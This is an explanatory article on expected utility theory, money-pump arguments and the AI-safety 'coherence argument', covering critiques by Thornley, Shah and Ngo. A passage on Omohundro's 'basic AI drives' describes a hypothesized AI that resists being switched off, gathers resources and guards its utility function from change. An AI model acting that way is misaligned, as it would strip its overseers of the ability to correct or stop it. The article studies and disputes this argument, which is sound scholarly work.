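# Must an agent that cannot be exploited maximize expected utility? Coherence and money-pump arguments without complete preferences or fixed outcomes

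## What do preferences, utility functions and money pumps mean here?

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and desires. The agent is usually a person, but it can be anything that chooses among options, such as a firm or a machine. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox view, a rational agent chooses as if it had assigned a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and then taken the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Economists and philosophers developed the theory for human choices, and writers on AI safety later used it to make a claim about machines, known as the coherence argument. The argument is that agents that do not maximize expected utility will sometimes pay for things they could have had for free, that advanced AI systems will not make this mistake, and that such systems will therefore maximize expected utility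 and pursue goals. Much of the dispute is about how finely outcomes may be described and whether an agent must be able to compare every pair of options.

### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An *outcome* is a description of how things turn out. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a short book defending expected utility theory, Gustafsson (2022) requires the description to include everything the agent cares about. Other theories allow coarser descriptions. A coarse description can count owning a bicycle as the same outcome whether or not the agent first turned down a car, while a finer one counts these as two outcomes.

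A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an even chance of tea or coffee. (Gustafsson calls this a "prospect".) A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with a single prize. The notation XpY stands for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Y with probability 1 − p, where X and Y may themselves be lotteries.

The basic relation is *weak preference*, written X ≿ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. For any pair, X ≿ Y can be true or false, and so can Y ≿ X, so there are four possible cases, and each has a name.

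| Is X ≿ Y? | Is Y ≿ X? | Relation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
| yes | yes | indifference | X ∼ Y |
| no | no | preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

The unfamiliar relation is the preferential gap in the last row. An agent has a gap between two options only if it would compare them and still find neither at least as good as the other. Never having thought about the pair is not enough, because for Gustafsson a preference is a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Complete preferences therefore require only a procedure that can rank any pair on demand, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

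Whether such gaps can exist depends partly on what we mean by preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that economists who equate preferences with choices get complete preferences automatically, because an agent that faces two options must end up with one of them. Most philosophers instead treat a preference as a judgment that explains the choice. On that view, an agent can have no ranking between, say, two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty.

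### The four axioms and what they buy

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem that connects such preferences to utilities. The version now standard uses four axioms, which hold for all lotteries X, Y and Z.

1. *Completeness*: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. The agent can compare any two lotteries, so it has no preferential gaps.
2. *Transitivity*: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Rankings carry over along a chain.
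3. *Independence*: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both sides does not disturb a strict preference.
4. *Continuity*: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. A mixture of the best and the worst can beat the middle option if the best is likely enough, and can lose to it if the worst is likely enough.

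Gustafsson gives one example that violates independence and another that violates continuity. In the independence example, someone prefers $1 million for sure to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Many people find this reversal natural, but it violates independence because the second pair is the first pair with a one-third chance of getting nothing mixed into each option. In the continuity example, someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the chance of a second bar. This violates continuity because they prefer no gamble between two bars and death to one bar for certain.

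The *representation theorem* concerns lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome o a number, such that for every X and Y

X ≿ Y exactly when Σ u(o)·p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o)·p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in lottery X, and each sum runs over all the outcomes. Both sides are expected utilities. Such an agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, and in that sense it maximizes expected utility. It need not calculate anything, or contain anything that corresponds to u. The function is a description of its preferences.

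Comparing gambles by their average utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. If the 5 is raised to 10, the ranking of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5. Preferences over lotteries fix the relative distances between outcomes as well as their order. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If they are 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok must be 4. The zero and unit can be chosen freely, as with temperature scales, and the preferences then determine every other utility. The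 utility function u is therefore unique up to positive linear transformation, meaning that any other function whose expected values represent the same preferences equals a·u + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

The theorem leaves open why an agent should satisfy the axioms in the first place. Money pumps are one attempt at a reason.

### The three-option money pump

A *money pump* is a series of offers, known in advance, that leaves an agent paying for what it could have kept for free. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey published the first example in 1955. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Alex prefers computers of type P to type Q, Q to R, and R to P. These preferences form a cycle, so they are not transitive. Alex would still have each preference if the preferred computer cost a dollar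 more.

Alex owns an R and has $100. A trader offers a Q in exchange for the R and a dollar, and Alex accepts, leaving $99. The trader then offers a P for the Q and a dollar, and Alex accepts again. Finally, the trader offers an R for the P and a dollar. Alex accepts and now has an R and $97. The trader can then make the same three offers again.

A *souring* of an option is a version of it that is certainly worse in some respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A *sweetening* is a version that is certainly better in some such respect and otherwise the same. For example, an R with $97 is a souring of an R with $100. A *dominated strategy* is one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Accepting all three trades is a dominated strategy, because refusing them all would have left Alex with the same computer and three more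 dollars.

There is an obvious reply. Alex looked at each trade as if it were the only one, and anybody who knew the whole series of offers would have thought ahead. Whether thinking ahead helps depends on how the agent does it, and decision theorists distinguish four ways of choosing in a series:

- *Myopic choice*: the agent treats each decision as if it were the last it would ever make.
- *Naive choice*: the agent finds a plan whose result it likes and sets out on it, without asking whether it will later want to leave the plan.
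- *Sophisticated choice*, or *backward induction*: the agent predicts what it would choose at the later points and takes those choices as given when it decides at the earlier ones.
- *Resolute choice*: the agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently had it never adopted the plan.

A sophisticated Alex avoids being exploited by the trader. At the third offer Alex would swap the P for an R, so accepting the second offer would leave Alex with an R and $97. Alex would rather keep the Q and $99, and so would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore means getting a Q for a dollar, which Alex considers a fair price. Alex makes that one trade and stops, without having paid for anything that was available for free.

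The trader can do better by asking for the money first. Gustafsson describes a pump of this kind, which he devised with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. In the computer example, Alex now starts with a P and $100. The trader first offers Alex the chance to pay a dollar to keep the P and receive no more offers. If Alex declines, the trader will offer to swap the P for a Q. If Alex declines that too, the trader will make a final offer to swap the P for an R.

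Alex reasons backward from the last offer, where Alex would take the R, because Alex prefers R to P. At the second offer, the choice is in effect between a Q now and an R later, and Alex would take the Q. So at the first offer Alex must choose between a P with $99 and a Q with $100, and prefers the P with $99. Alex pays the dollar, although declining every offer would have left Alex with the P and all $100. Foresight leads to this loss. Paying is sensible for someone who can predict the later choices, so Gustafsson blames the circular preferences rather than the payment.

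This pump is *forcing* because at every step the agent's preferences require the choice that leads to the loss. In a *non-forcing* pump, the preferences permit every step but do not require all of them, so the agent may or may not take the loss. The trader therefore can't count on a profit and may only swap one item for another. A non-forcing pump is also weaker evidence against the preferences, because an agent can keep them and still avoid the loss. The simplest pump against preferential gaps is non-forcing.

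### Telling a gap from indifference

An agent that is indifferent between two options strictly prefers neither, and the same is true of an agent that has a gap between them. The difference shows when one of the options changes slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who does not rank a six-day beach holiday with her children above a two-month painting course, or the course above the holiday. If she regarded them as exactly equal, a seventh day at the beach should make her prefer the holiday. But she still does not rank the holiday above the course, even though the longer holiday is plainly better than the shorter one.

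To make the same point with numbers, suppose an agent scores its options on two measures and has no rate of exchange between them. It finds X at least as good as Y only if X scores at least as high as Y on both. It strictly prefers X if, in addition, X scores higher on at least one. The agent has four options: A, a souring of A (A-), a sweetening of A (A+), and a rather different option B.

| Option | First measure | Second measure | Compared with B |
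|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 3.2 | 1.2 | gap |
| A | 3 | 1 | gap |
| A- | 2.8 | 0.8 | gap |
| B | 1 | 3 | – |

A+ is better than A on both measures, and A is better than A- on both, so A+ ≻ A ≻ A-. B is worse than all three on the first measure and better than all three on the second, so the agent has a gap between B and each of them. When A is available, choosing A- would be dominated but choosing B would not, because B is better than A on the second measure.

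An agent that instead adds the two scores gives A and B a total of 4 each, so it is indifferent between them. A- totals 3.6, which is worse than B, and A+ totals 4.4, which is better. Any change in the total, however small, breaks the tie. An observer who saw only choices between A and B could not tell the two agents apart, since both might pick either option. Choices between A- and B would distinguish them, because the adding agent always takes B, while the other may still take either.

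The insensitivity has limits. Lowering both of A's scores by 2 points gives (1, −1), which B beats, and raising both by 2 gives (5, 3), which beats B. Smaller changes leave the gap in place. Souring B slightly, to (0.8, 2.8), also leaves a gap with A. Gustafsson makes insensitivity to at least some sourings part of the definition of a preferential gap. Otherwise, someone could relabel all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifferences as gaps without changing any of its choices, and the completeness axiom would have no practical content.

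The two-measure agent's preferences are transitive, and they satisfy independence if it scores a lottery by its average on each measure. Continuity can fail when two options tie on one of the measures, but none of these four do. Still, no single utility function represents the agent's preferences. Such a function would have to give A and B the same number, since the agent strictly prefers neither, and B and A- the same number for the same reason. A and A- would then have equal utility, although the agent strictly prefers A. Theorems that don't assume completeness represent such an agent with a set of utility functions rather than one.

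## What was the coherence argument, and do the theorems it cites state it?

In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro ran a company that was trying to build AI systems able to inspect and rewrite their own software. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, published that year, he wrote that he thought people could predict how such a system would behave after many rounds of rewriting itself. He argued that self-improvement would turn the system, whatever its initial design, into the expected-utility maximizer of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. This seems to have been the first version of the coherence argument.

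### Omohundro's vulnerabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from axioms. In a talk at the 2007 Singularity Summit, Omohundro said it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history will obey a particular list of axioms, but easier to argue that it will lose something by disobeying them. He therefore based his version on what he called vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. The resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), which every computation and physical task requires.

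His simplest example is a traveller who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Like Alex with the computers, the traveller goes round in circles, but loses time and fuel. The other vulnerabilities Omohundro describes involve chance, either with known probabilities, as on a roulette wheel, or with probabilities that each bettor has to estimate, as in a horse race. In those cases, a bookmaker may be able to offer the system a set of bets that it will accept and that will lose it money whatever happens. At Stanford the following month, Omohundro summed up the theorem by saying that an agent that does not behave as if it maximizes expected utility "is vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit".

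Omohundro argued that an AI system would get rid of its vulnerabilities, even though animals and people keep many of theirs. He told the summit about a bird that took its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours, then came back every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed the habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but it only corrects mistakes in situations that actually arise. A system that can read its own code can also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet and repair them. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro added that the repair must not take too many resources.

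People do not fit this prediction well. *AI prediction case study 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Omohundro's argument, points out that people seldom try to become more rational, and that some have deliberately avoided it. The Puritan John Cotton, for example, warned that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan. Omohundro answered that a self-improving machine could redesign itself at will, which people cannot do.

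In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that goal-driven systems, by their nature, have tendencies that nobody needs to program in. He called these tendencies "drives", and they are the best-known part of the argument. Suppose a chess machine's utility is the number of games it wins in the future. If somebody switches it off, it wins no more games, so it will try to prevent that. More computers and energy would help it win more games, so it will try to get them. If somebody changed its utility function, its future self would work towards something else, so it will guard the function too. Omohundro did allow that designers could counteract a drive by giving the system a goal that explicitly opposed it.

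### Yudkowsky's trades

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, generalized the argument so that it does not depend on machines rewriting themselves. In a 2016 talk, he argued that an agent that avoids certain self-defeating behaviours will act as if it has a utility function. He set out the reasoning the following year in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay built around small examples.

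In one of them, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange and makes three trades.

| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 8 | 1 |
| gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice has lost three apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate explains her trades, because the first is worth making only if an orange is worth at least four apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most two. Yudkowsky claims more generally that whenever no set of relative values fits an agent's trades, the agent could have rearranged them and ended up with more. This claim covers only the agent's observable behaviour, and only the trades it makes. Alice could have kept her three apples by refusing to trade, even if she had no view on what an orange is worth.

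Another example uses preferences that violate independence, like the earlier ones over $1 million and $3 million. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, and also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m).

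Yudkowsky turns this into a loss by imagining a switch set to A and someone about to flip a coin. The player gets nothing if the coin lands heads, but if it lands tails, they get $1 million with the switch at A or a 90% chance of $5 million with the switch at B. Before the flip, the choice is between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. The player prefers the 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. The coin lands tails, and the choice is now between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million. The player prefers the certain $1 million, so they pay another penny to move the switch back to A, and have spent two cents to leave it where it started.

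This player does not look ahead. A player who did would foresee the second payment and decline to make the first, just as a sophisticated Alex stopped trading computers after one swap. The example therefore does not yet show that a player with foresight can be exploited. In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. For the real argument, he refers readers to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

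### The steps, and who claimed which

With Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's versions combined, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that does not behave as an expected-utility maximizer will pursue dominated strategies in some situations.
2. Advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So advanced AI systems will behave as expected-utility maximizers.
4. Expected-utility maximizers pursue goals in the world, and for almost any goal they will gather resources, resist shutdown and protect the goal from change.
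5. So advanced AI systems will do these things.

The first three steps go from avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility, and the last two go from there to goals and drives. People disagree about whether Omohundro and Yudkowsky meant the theorems to support step 4, or only to describe how an agent that already has goals should reason.

Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's own words mostly fit the narrower reading. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro began by defining an intelligent system as one that is "attempting to accomplish some goal". He assumed the goal, and the theorem describes how a system with several goals will come to weigh them against each other. In his essay, Yudkowsky likewise assumes that Alice wants fruit. He concludes that a sufficiently advanced AI would probably look to us as if it had probabilities and utilities, and he makes no argument there about shutdown or resources.

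Other writers have drawn the larger conclusion, and Omohundro's own language encouraged them. He applied his argument to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, whether its builders used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed this literature in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and found that authors typically go on from expected utility to goal-directed and potentially dangerous behaviour. One post that he quotes describes a view on which "no Dutch booking" implies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which in turn imply "AI risk". (A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.)

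If the narrower reading is right, we need a separate argument to show that advanced AI will have goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes this point, noting that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their choices might thwart. Step 4 also faces the objection that every behaviour maximizes some utility function if the agent may care about whole histories.

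### What each theorem assumes and proves

Thornley criticizes step 1, which authors often support by saying that "coherence theorems" prove it. Thornley checked the theorems they cite, and none of them states it.

| Result | Starts from | Proves | About dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Known probabilities; preferences over lotteries | The agent is representable as an expected-utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness and the other three axioms | No |
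| Savage | Preferences over acts with uncertain results, satisfying a list of axioms that includes completeness | A utility function and a probability function together represent the preferences | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions, satisfying axioms that include completeness | Utilities and probabilities together represent the preferences | No |
| Dutch book argument for probabilities | An agent that bets in line with its degrees of belief | A set of bets can guarantee it a loss if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability | Yes, but it limits only beliefs |
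| Dutch book argument for updating | The same, with bets before and after new evidence | A set of bets can guarantee it a loss if and only if it updates by some rule other than conditional probability | Yes, but it limits only beliefs |
| Cox | Axioms about degrees of belief | Degrees of belief work like probabilities | No |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences over what happens in each possible state of the world | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Yes |

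The Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey results are representation theorems, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. When probabilities are subjective, such a theorem supplies a probability function as well as a utility function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. All three results assume completeness, and none establishes whether an agent with preferential gaps will lose anything because of those gaps. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, comes close to acknowledging this. It describes one class of theorems that connect incoherence with dominated strategies, and another that assume coherence properties and map them onto a mathematical structure.

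The Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts, and it loses 0.2 apples however the coin lands. The mistake is in the agent's probabilities, and correcting them would not determine how it ranks apples against oranges. An agent with flawless probabilities can still have preferential gaps.

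### The complete class theorem

Wald's theorem is the best candidate for step 1, because it goes from avoiding dominated strategies to maximizing expected utility. Suppose a stallholder must choose what to stock before knowing the weather. Each number measures how good a result is for the stallholder.

| Stock | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 4 | 0 |
| Ice cream | 0 | 4 |
| Newspapers | 1 | 1 |

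Neither umbrellas nor ice cream beats newspapers in both kinds of weather. But the stallholder could toss a fair coin to choose between umbrellas and ice cream, and that policy averages 2 whether it rains or not, so it dominates selling newspapers. Newspapers also fail to maximize expected utility, whatever the chance of rain. If that chance is p, umbrellas average 4p and ice cream averages 4(1 − p). Newspapers would do at least as well as both only if p were at most 1/4 and at least 3/4, which is impossible.

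Now suppose newspapers score 3 in either weather. No policy dominates them any more, and when the chance of rain is 1/2 they have the highest expected utility, 3 against 2. The theorem shows that the two properties always go together in this way. It also covers policies that depend on observations, such as "stock umbrellas if the forecast is for rain". Such a policy's score in each kind of weather is an average over the forecasts the stallholder might see.

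The theorem supplies the probabilities but takes the utilities as given. The table already has a single number for each result, and comparing the coin toss with newspapers means averaging those numbers. A stallholder who cares about both income and free time, and has no rate of exchange between them, cannot fill in the table. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent must have them. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's own summary of the theorem, which is that a rule for acting on observations either corresponds to updating one's beliefs by Bayes' rule or is dominated by a strategy that does.

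One could try to avoid this by giving income and free time separate columns. The theorem would then assign weights to them as well as to the weather, and any undominated policy would maximize some weighted total. But those weights are only guaranteed to fit that one table. The stallholder might act on different weights in a different decision, whereas maximizing a utility function requires the same weights every time.

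### The gaps in Omohundro's derivation

Omohundro tried to prove step 1, which the standard theorems were not meant to do. In the appendix to his 2007 paper, he tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. According to Thornley, the proof leaves out completeness and continuity.

The first omission concerns circular preferences. An agent that must never drive in circles needs strict preferences that contain no loops. Thornley objects that Omohundro treats this condition as transitivity, and then treats transitivity as a single ranking of all options. Neither step is valid. A traveller might prefer Berkeley to San Francisco and San Francisco to Palo Alto, but have a preferential gap between Berkeley and Palo Alto. These preferences contain no loop but are not transitive. The agent that scores options on two measures has transitive preferences,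 but no utility function represents them.

In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro said that the theorem requires all possible outcomes to be comparable. He thought this was reasonable because the system might face a choice between any two outcomes and would have to pick one. But an agent can pick one of two options and still have a preferential gap between them. The two-measure agent can pick A over B today and B over A+ tomorrow without ever choosing against its preferences. Equating preferences with choices would make any two options comparable, but the agent's choices may not form a consistent ranking, and the derivation was supposed to establish consistency.

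The part about known probabilities omits continuity. The person who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar can satisfy the other three axioms, but no single utility function represents that person's preferences, because survival would have to count for infinitely more than candy. Omohundro called this argument a simpler variant of one that the economist Jerry Green published in 1987. Thornley points out that Green assumed every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence, and claimed only qualified support for independence.

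Gustafsson's 2022 book offers a money pump for each of the four axioms, but the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so the case for those three axioms depends on the pump for completeness. Thornley also stresses that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how the agent chooses in a series of decisions. Gustafsson argues that rational agents ought to satisfy the axioms, whereas proponents of the coherence argument predict that advanced AI systems will satisfy them.

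### Two replies

Some readers thought that Thornley's title went too far. Yudkowsky had loosely described coherence theorems as results showing that an agent that avoids some form of self-defeating behaviour must be consistent in some way. Such results exist, and a commenter on Thornley's essay proved one. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, where a negative price means it would have to be paid to move. Suppose also that no round trip costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to go from world 3 back to world 1.

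The commenter acknowledged that giving the agent a price for every move assumes completeness, but added that a plain-English summary shouldn't be expected to list all of a theorem's assumptions. Thornley replied that the result rules out loops but does not make the agent an expected-utility maximizer. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics. None of the theorems in the table shows that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to make an agent maximize expected utility. They still disagreed about whether earlier authors had ever said otherwise.

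The other reply accepts that completeness needs an argument and offers a short one based on trading. An agent owns A, strictly prefers A to A-, and has preferential gaps between A and B and between B and A-. Its preferences allow it to swap A for B and then B for A-. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with A- when it could have kept A. On this view, an agent must have no preferential gaps if it is never to risk such a loss. Thornley disagrees because he thinks the agent can adopt a policy that rules out the second swap.

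## Does maximizing expected utility rule out any behaviour if agents may care about whole histories?

Thornley criticizes the first step of the coherence argument. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had earlier granted that step and criticized the fourth, from maximizing expected utility to pursuing goals, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He argued that every possible behaviour maximizes expected utility for some utility function. If so, we can't predict anything about what an AI system will do just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility.

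### A utility function for any policy

A *history* is the full sequence of states and actions that an agent passes through. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action after any history so far. For any policy, we can define a utility function over complete histories:

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy would take at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

The expected utility of any way of acting is then the probability that it leads to a history scoring 1, so it can't exceed 1. An agent that follows the policy always ends up with such a history, so its expected utility is exactly 1 and the policy maximizes expected utility. The proof assumes nothing about the policy, so it applies to all policies, including pointless ones.

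Shah's best-known example is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose the robot acts three times, and each time it can twitch (T) or stay still (S), so there are eight possible histories. The table gives the utility function fitted to the policy "always twitch", the one fitted to the policy "alternate, starting with a twitch", and a function that just counts twitches.

| History | Fitted to "always twitch" | Fitted to "alternate" | Number of twitches |
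|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| TTS | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TST | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| TSS | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| STT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| STS | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SST | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SSS | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that always twitches produces TTT, the only history that scores 1 on the function fitted to it. A robot that alternates produces TST, which is the best history on its own function. We can fit a function to each of the other six histories in the same way, so whatever a robot does in these three steps maximizes some utility function.

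Counting twitches also puts TTT at the top, so it describes the robot's behaviour equally well. The difference between the two utility functions would matter if the robot could break down. A commenter on Shah's essay worried that a robot trying to twitch as much as possible might gather resources to protect itself. Shah agreed that such a robot would be a threat, but he had in mind something more like a random number generator wired to a set of motors. That robot does nothing about a breakdown, and the utility function that fits its behaviour gives 1 to the history in which it breaks at exactly that moment.

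The construction also works when the environment is random. Suppose a lamp lights up red or green with equal chances before each action, and the history records the colours. Each step now has four possibilities, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories. The robot that always twitches could end up with any of eight, depending on the lamp's colours. Its fitted function gives 1 to all eight, so its expected utility is 1. If it instead stayed still when the third light was red, it would score 1 only half the time, and its expected utility would be 1/2. A robot that twitches on green and stays still on red also has eight possible histories, and a different function gives 1 to those. We can even fit a robot that tosses its own coin before each action by giving 1 to every history the coin could produce, although other policies may then do equally well.

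Shah noted that others had used this construction before. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues used a version of it to argue that a suitable reward function exists for an AI system that does what its user intends. They took H to be the set of histories in which the system behaves well, and rewarded the system every few steps if and only if its history belonged to H. The best policy for that reward produces a history in H with probability 1.

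Shah's own formula gives the agent a point each time it does what the policy would do next. A commenter pointed out that this can fail when a history may end early. Suppose the policy is to switch off at the first step, and to twitch at any later step if still running. Following the policy earns one point, but staying on at the first step and then twitching twice earns two. The problem disappears if the agent gets no more points once it departs from the policy, as in the whole-history formula above. Shah replied that he had assumed endless histories, for which either formula works.

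### What the axioms add

Shah explains this result by pointing out that most of the axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem concern lotteries. In a world without chance, independence and continuity have nothing to apply to, and the remaining axioms require only a consistent ranking of outcomes. If we see only that an agent brings about one whole history instead of others, we can always supply such a ranking by putting that history at the top.

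In a later comment, Shah used this point against basing predictions of catastrophe on the theorem. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it can predict exactly what will happen. In that world, the theorem implies little more than that the system's choices will be transitive, and it is hard to see how transitivity alone could lead to catastrophe.

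Shah therefore reads a utility function as a compact description of an agent's choices. With 64 outcomes, as in the lamp example, we could describe the agent by listing its choice from each of the 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. If its choices are transitive, a ranked list of the 64 outcomes is enough. With lotteries there are infinitely many options, so we could not list every pair. But if the agent satisfies the axioms, we need only 64 numbers, one for each outcome, because it chooses whichever lottery has the higher probability-weighted average of those numbers.

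The theorem allows the utilities to be anything. People often draw stronger conclusions by adding conditions, such as that more money is always better, but these conditions do not come from the theorem. How dangerous an AI system is depends mostly on which outcomes it ranks highly, and the axioms do not determine that.

### What follows, and what does not

If outcomes may be whole histories, the claim that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility is true but excludes no behaviour. The further claim that expected-utility maximizers gather resources and resist shutdown is then false in general, because the twitching robot does neither. Shah's two other counterexamples are an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. No trader can exploit these agents in any clear sense, because it is hard to say what they would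 count as a loss. We could define their preferences as what they would choose after thinking for a long time, but Shah points out that we could apply the same definition to a thermostat or a rock.

Shah answers the objection that none of these agents is intelligent by saying that one of them could contain a very accurate model of the world, including how to change it, with no connection between the model and its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but says that this is a fact about the people who build machines, and that we can't derive it from the machine's intelligence.

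The result also weakens a common argument that an AI system with a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous. Suppose a function is meant to give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. This small error can cause nothing worse than a stubbed toe. The argument is more convincing when the function gets a major concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Functions built from such concepts are a small, unusual group, and Shah expects them to produce goal-directed behaviour.

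These points don't show that AI is safe. Shah expected that a system with an explicitly written utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that fits inside a machine has to be fairly simple. He also thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems. He later described the essay as showing that arguments for AI risk rest on intuitions, not provable theorems, though the intuitions could still be right. Yudkowsky has replied that training would remove preferences for pointless histories, but that claim about training needs its own evidence.

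In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's proof and extended it to every object in the universe. Each object perfectly maximizes a function that gives 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any other effects. But Fernandez argued that when it is a good idea to model something as an expected-utility maximizer, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model. This is plausible for the twitching robot, because we must already know its policy to write down its function, so the function can't help us predict anything. A function that counted paperclips might help us predict what a machine would do in a factory we had never seen. But we would first need evidence that the machine behaves as if it cares about paperclips, which the theorem does not provide.

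### States of the world instead of histories

One could try to avoid the problem by insisting that agents care about states of the world at a single moment. The AI researcher Richard Ngo considered this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). In his example, an agent like Omohundro's traveller makes a round trip through three cities, paying $50 for each leg and ending up back in San Francisco. If outcomes are states, the agent has spent $150 to get back to where it started. But if they are histories, the agent may like going round in circles, in which case the trip is better than staying put in a respect it cares about and is not a dominated strategy. Ngo infers that Yudkowsky did not mean outcomes to be whole histories, since Yudkowsky treats such trips as incoherent.

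But no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states. Ngo adds that such a requirement would exclude ordinary goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. There may be no snapshot of the world that shows whether she has succeeded, because the records for earlier years may be lost or forged. Shah suggested the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. Many people care about how they act as well as about the results, and Ngo thinks that histories describe their values better than states do.

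Defining preferences over states also fails to give a clear test of coherence. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is slightly older, may be sunburned, and remembers the trip, so strictly speaking this is a new state, and the agent may prefer it to the old one. We normally ignore such details. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call the person inconsistent, although the second choice leads to a state that includes the memory of refusing. Ngo argues that the theorems do not specify which differences an agent should ignore. Philosophers call describing outcomes this finely "fine individuation", and some had already worried that it makes the axioms trivial.

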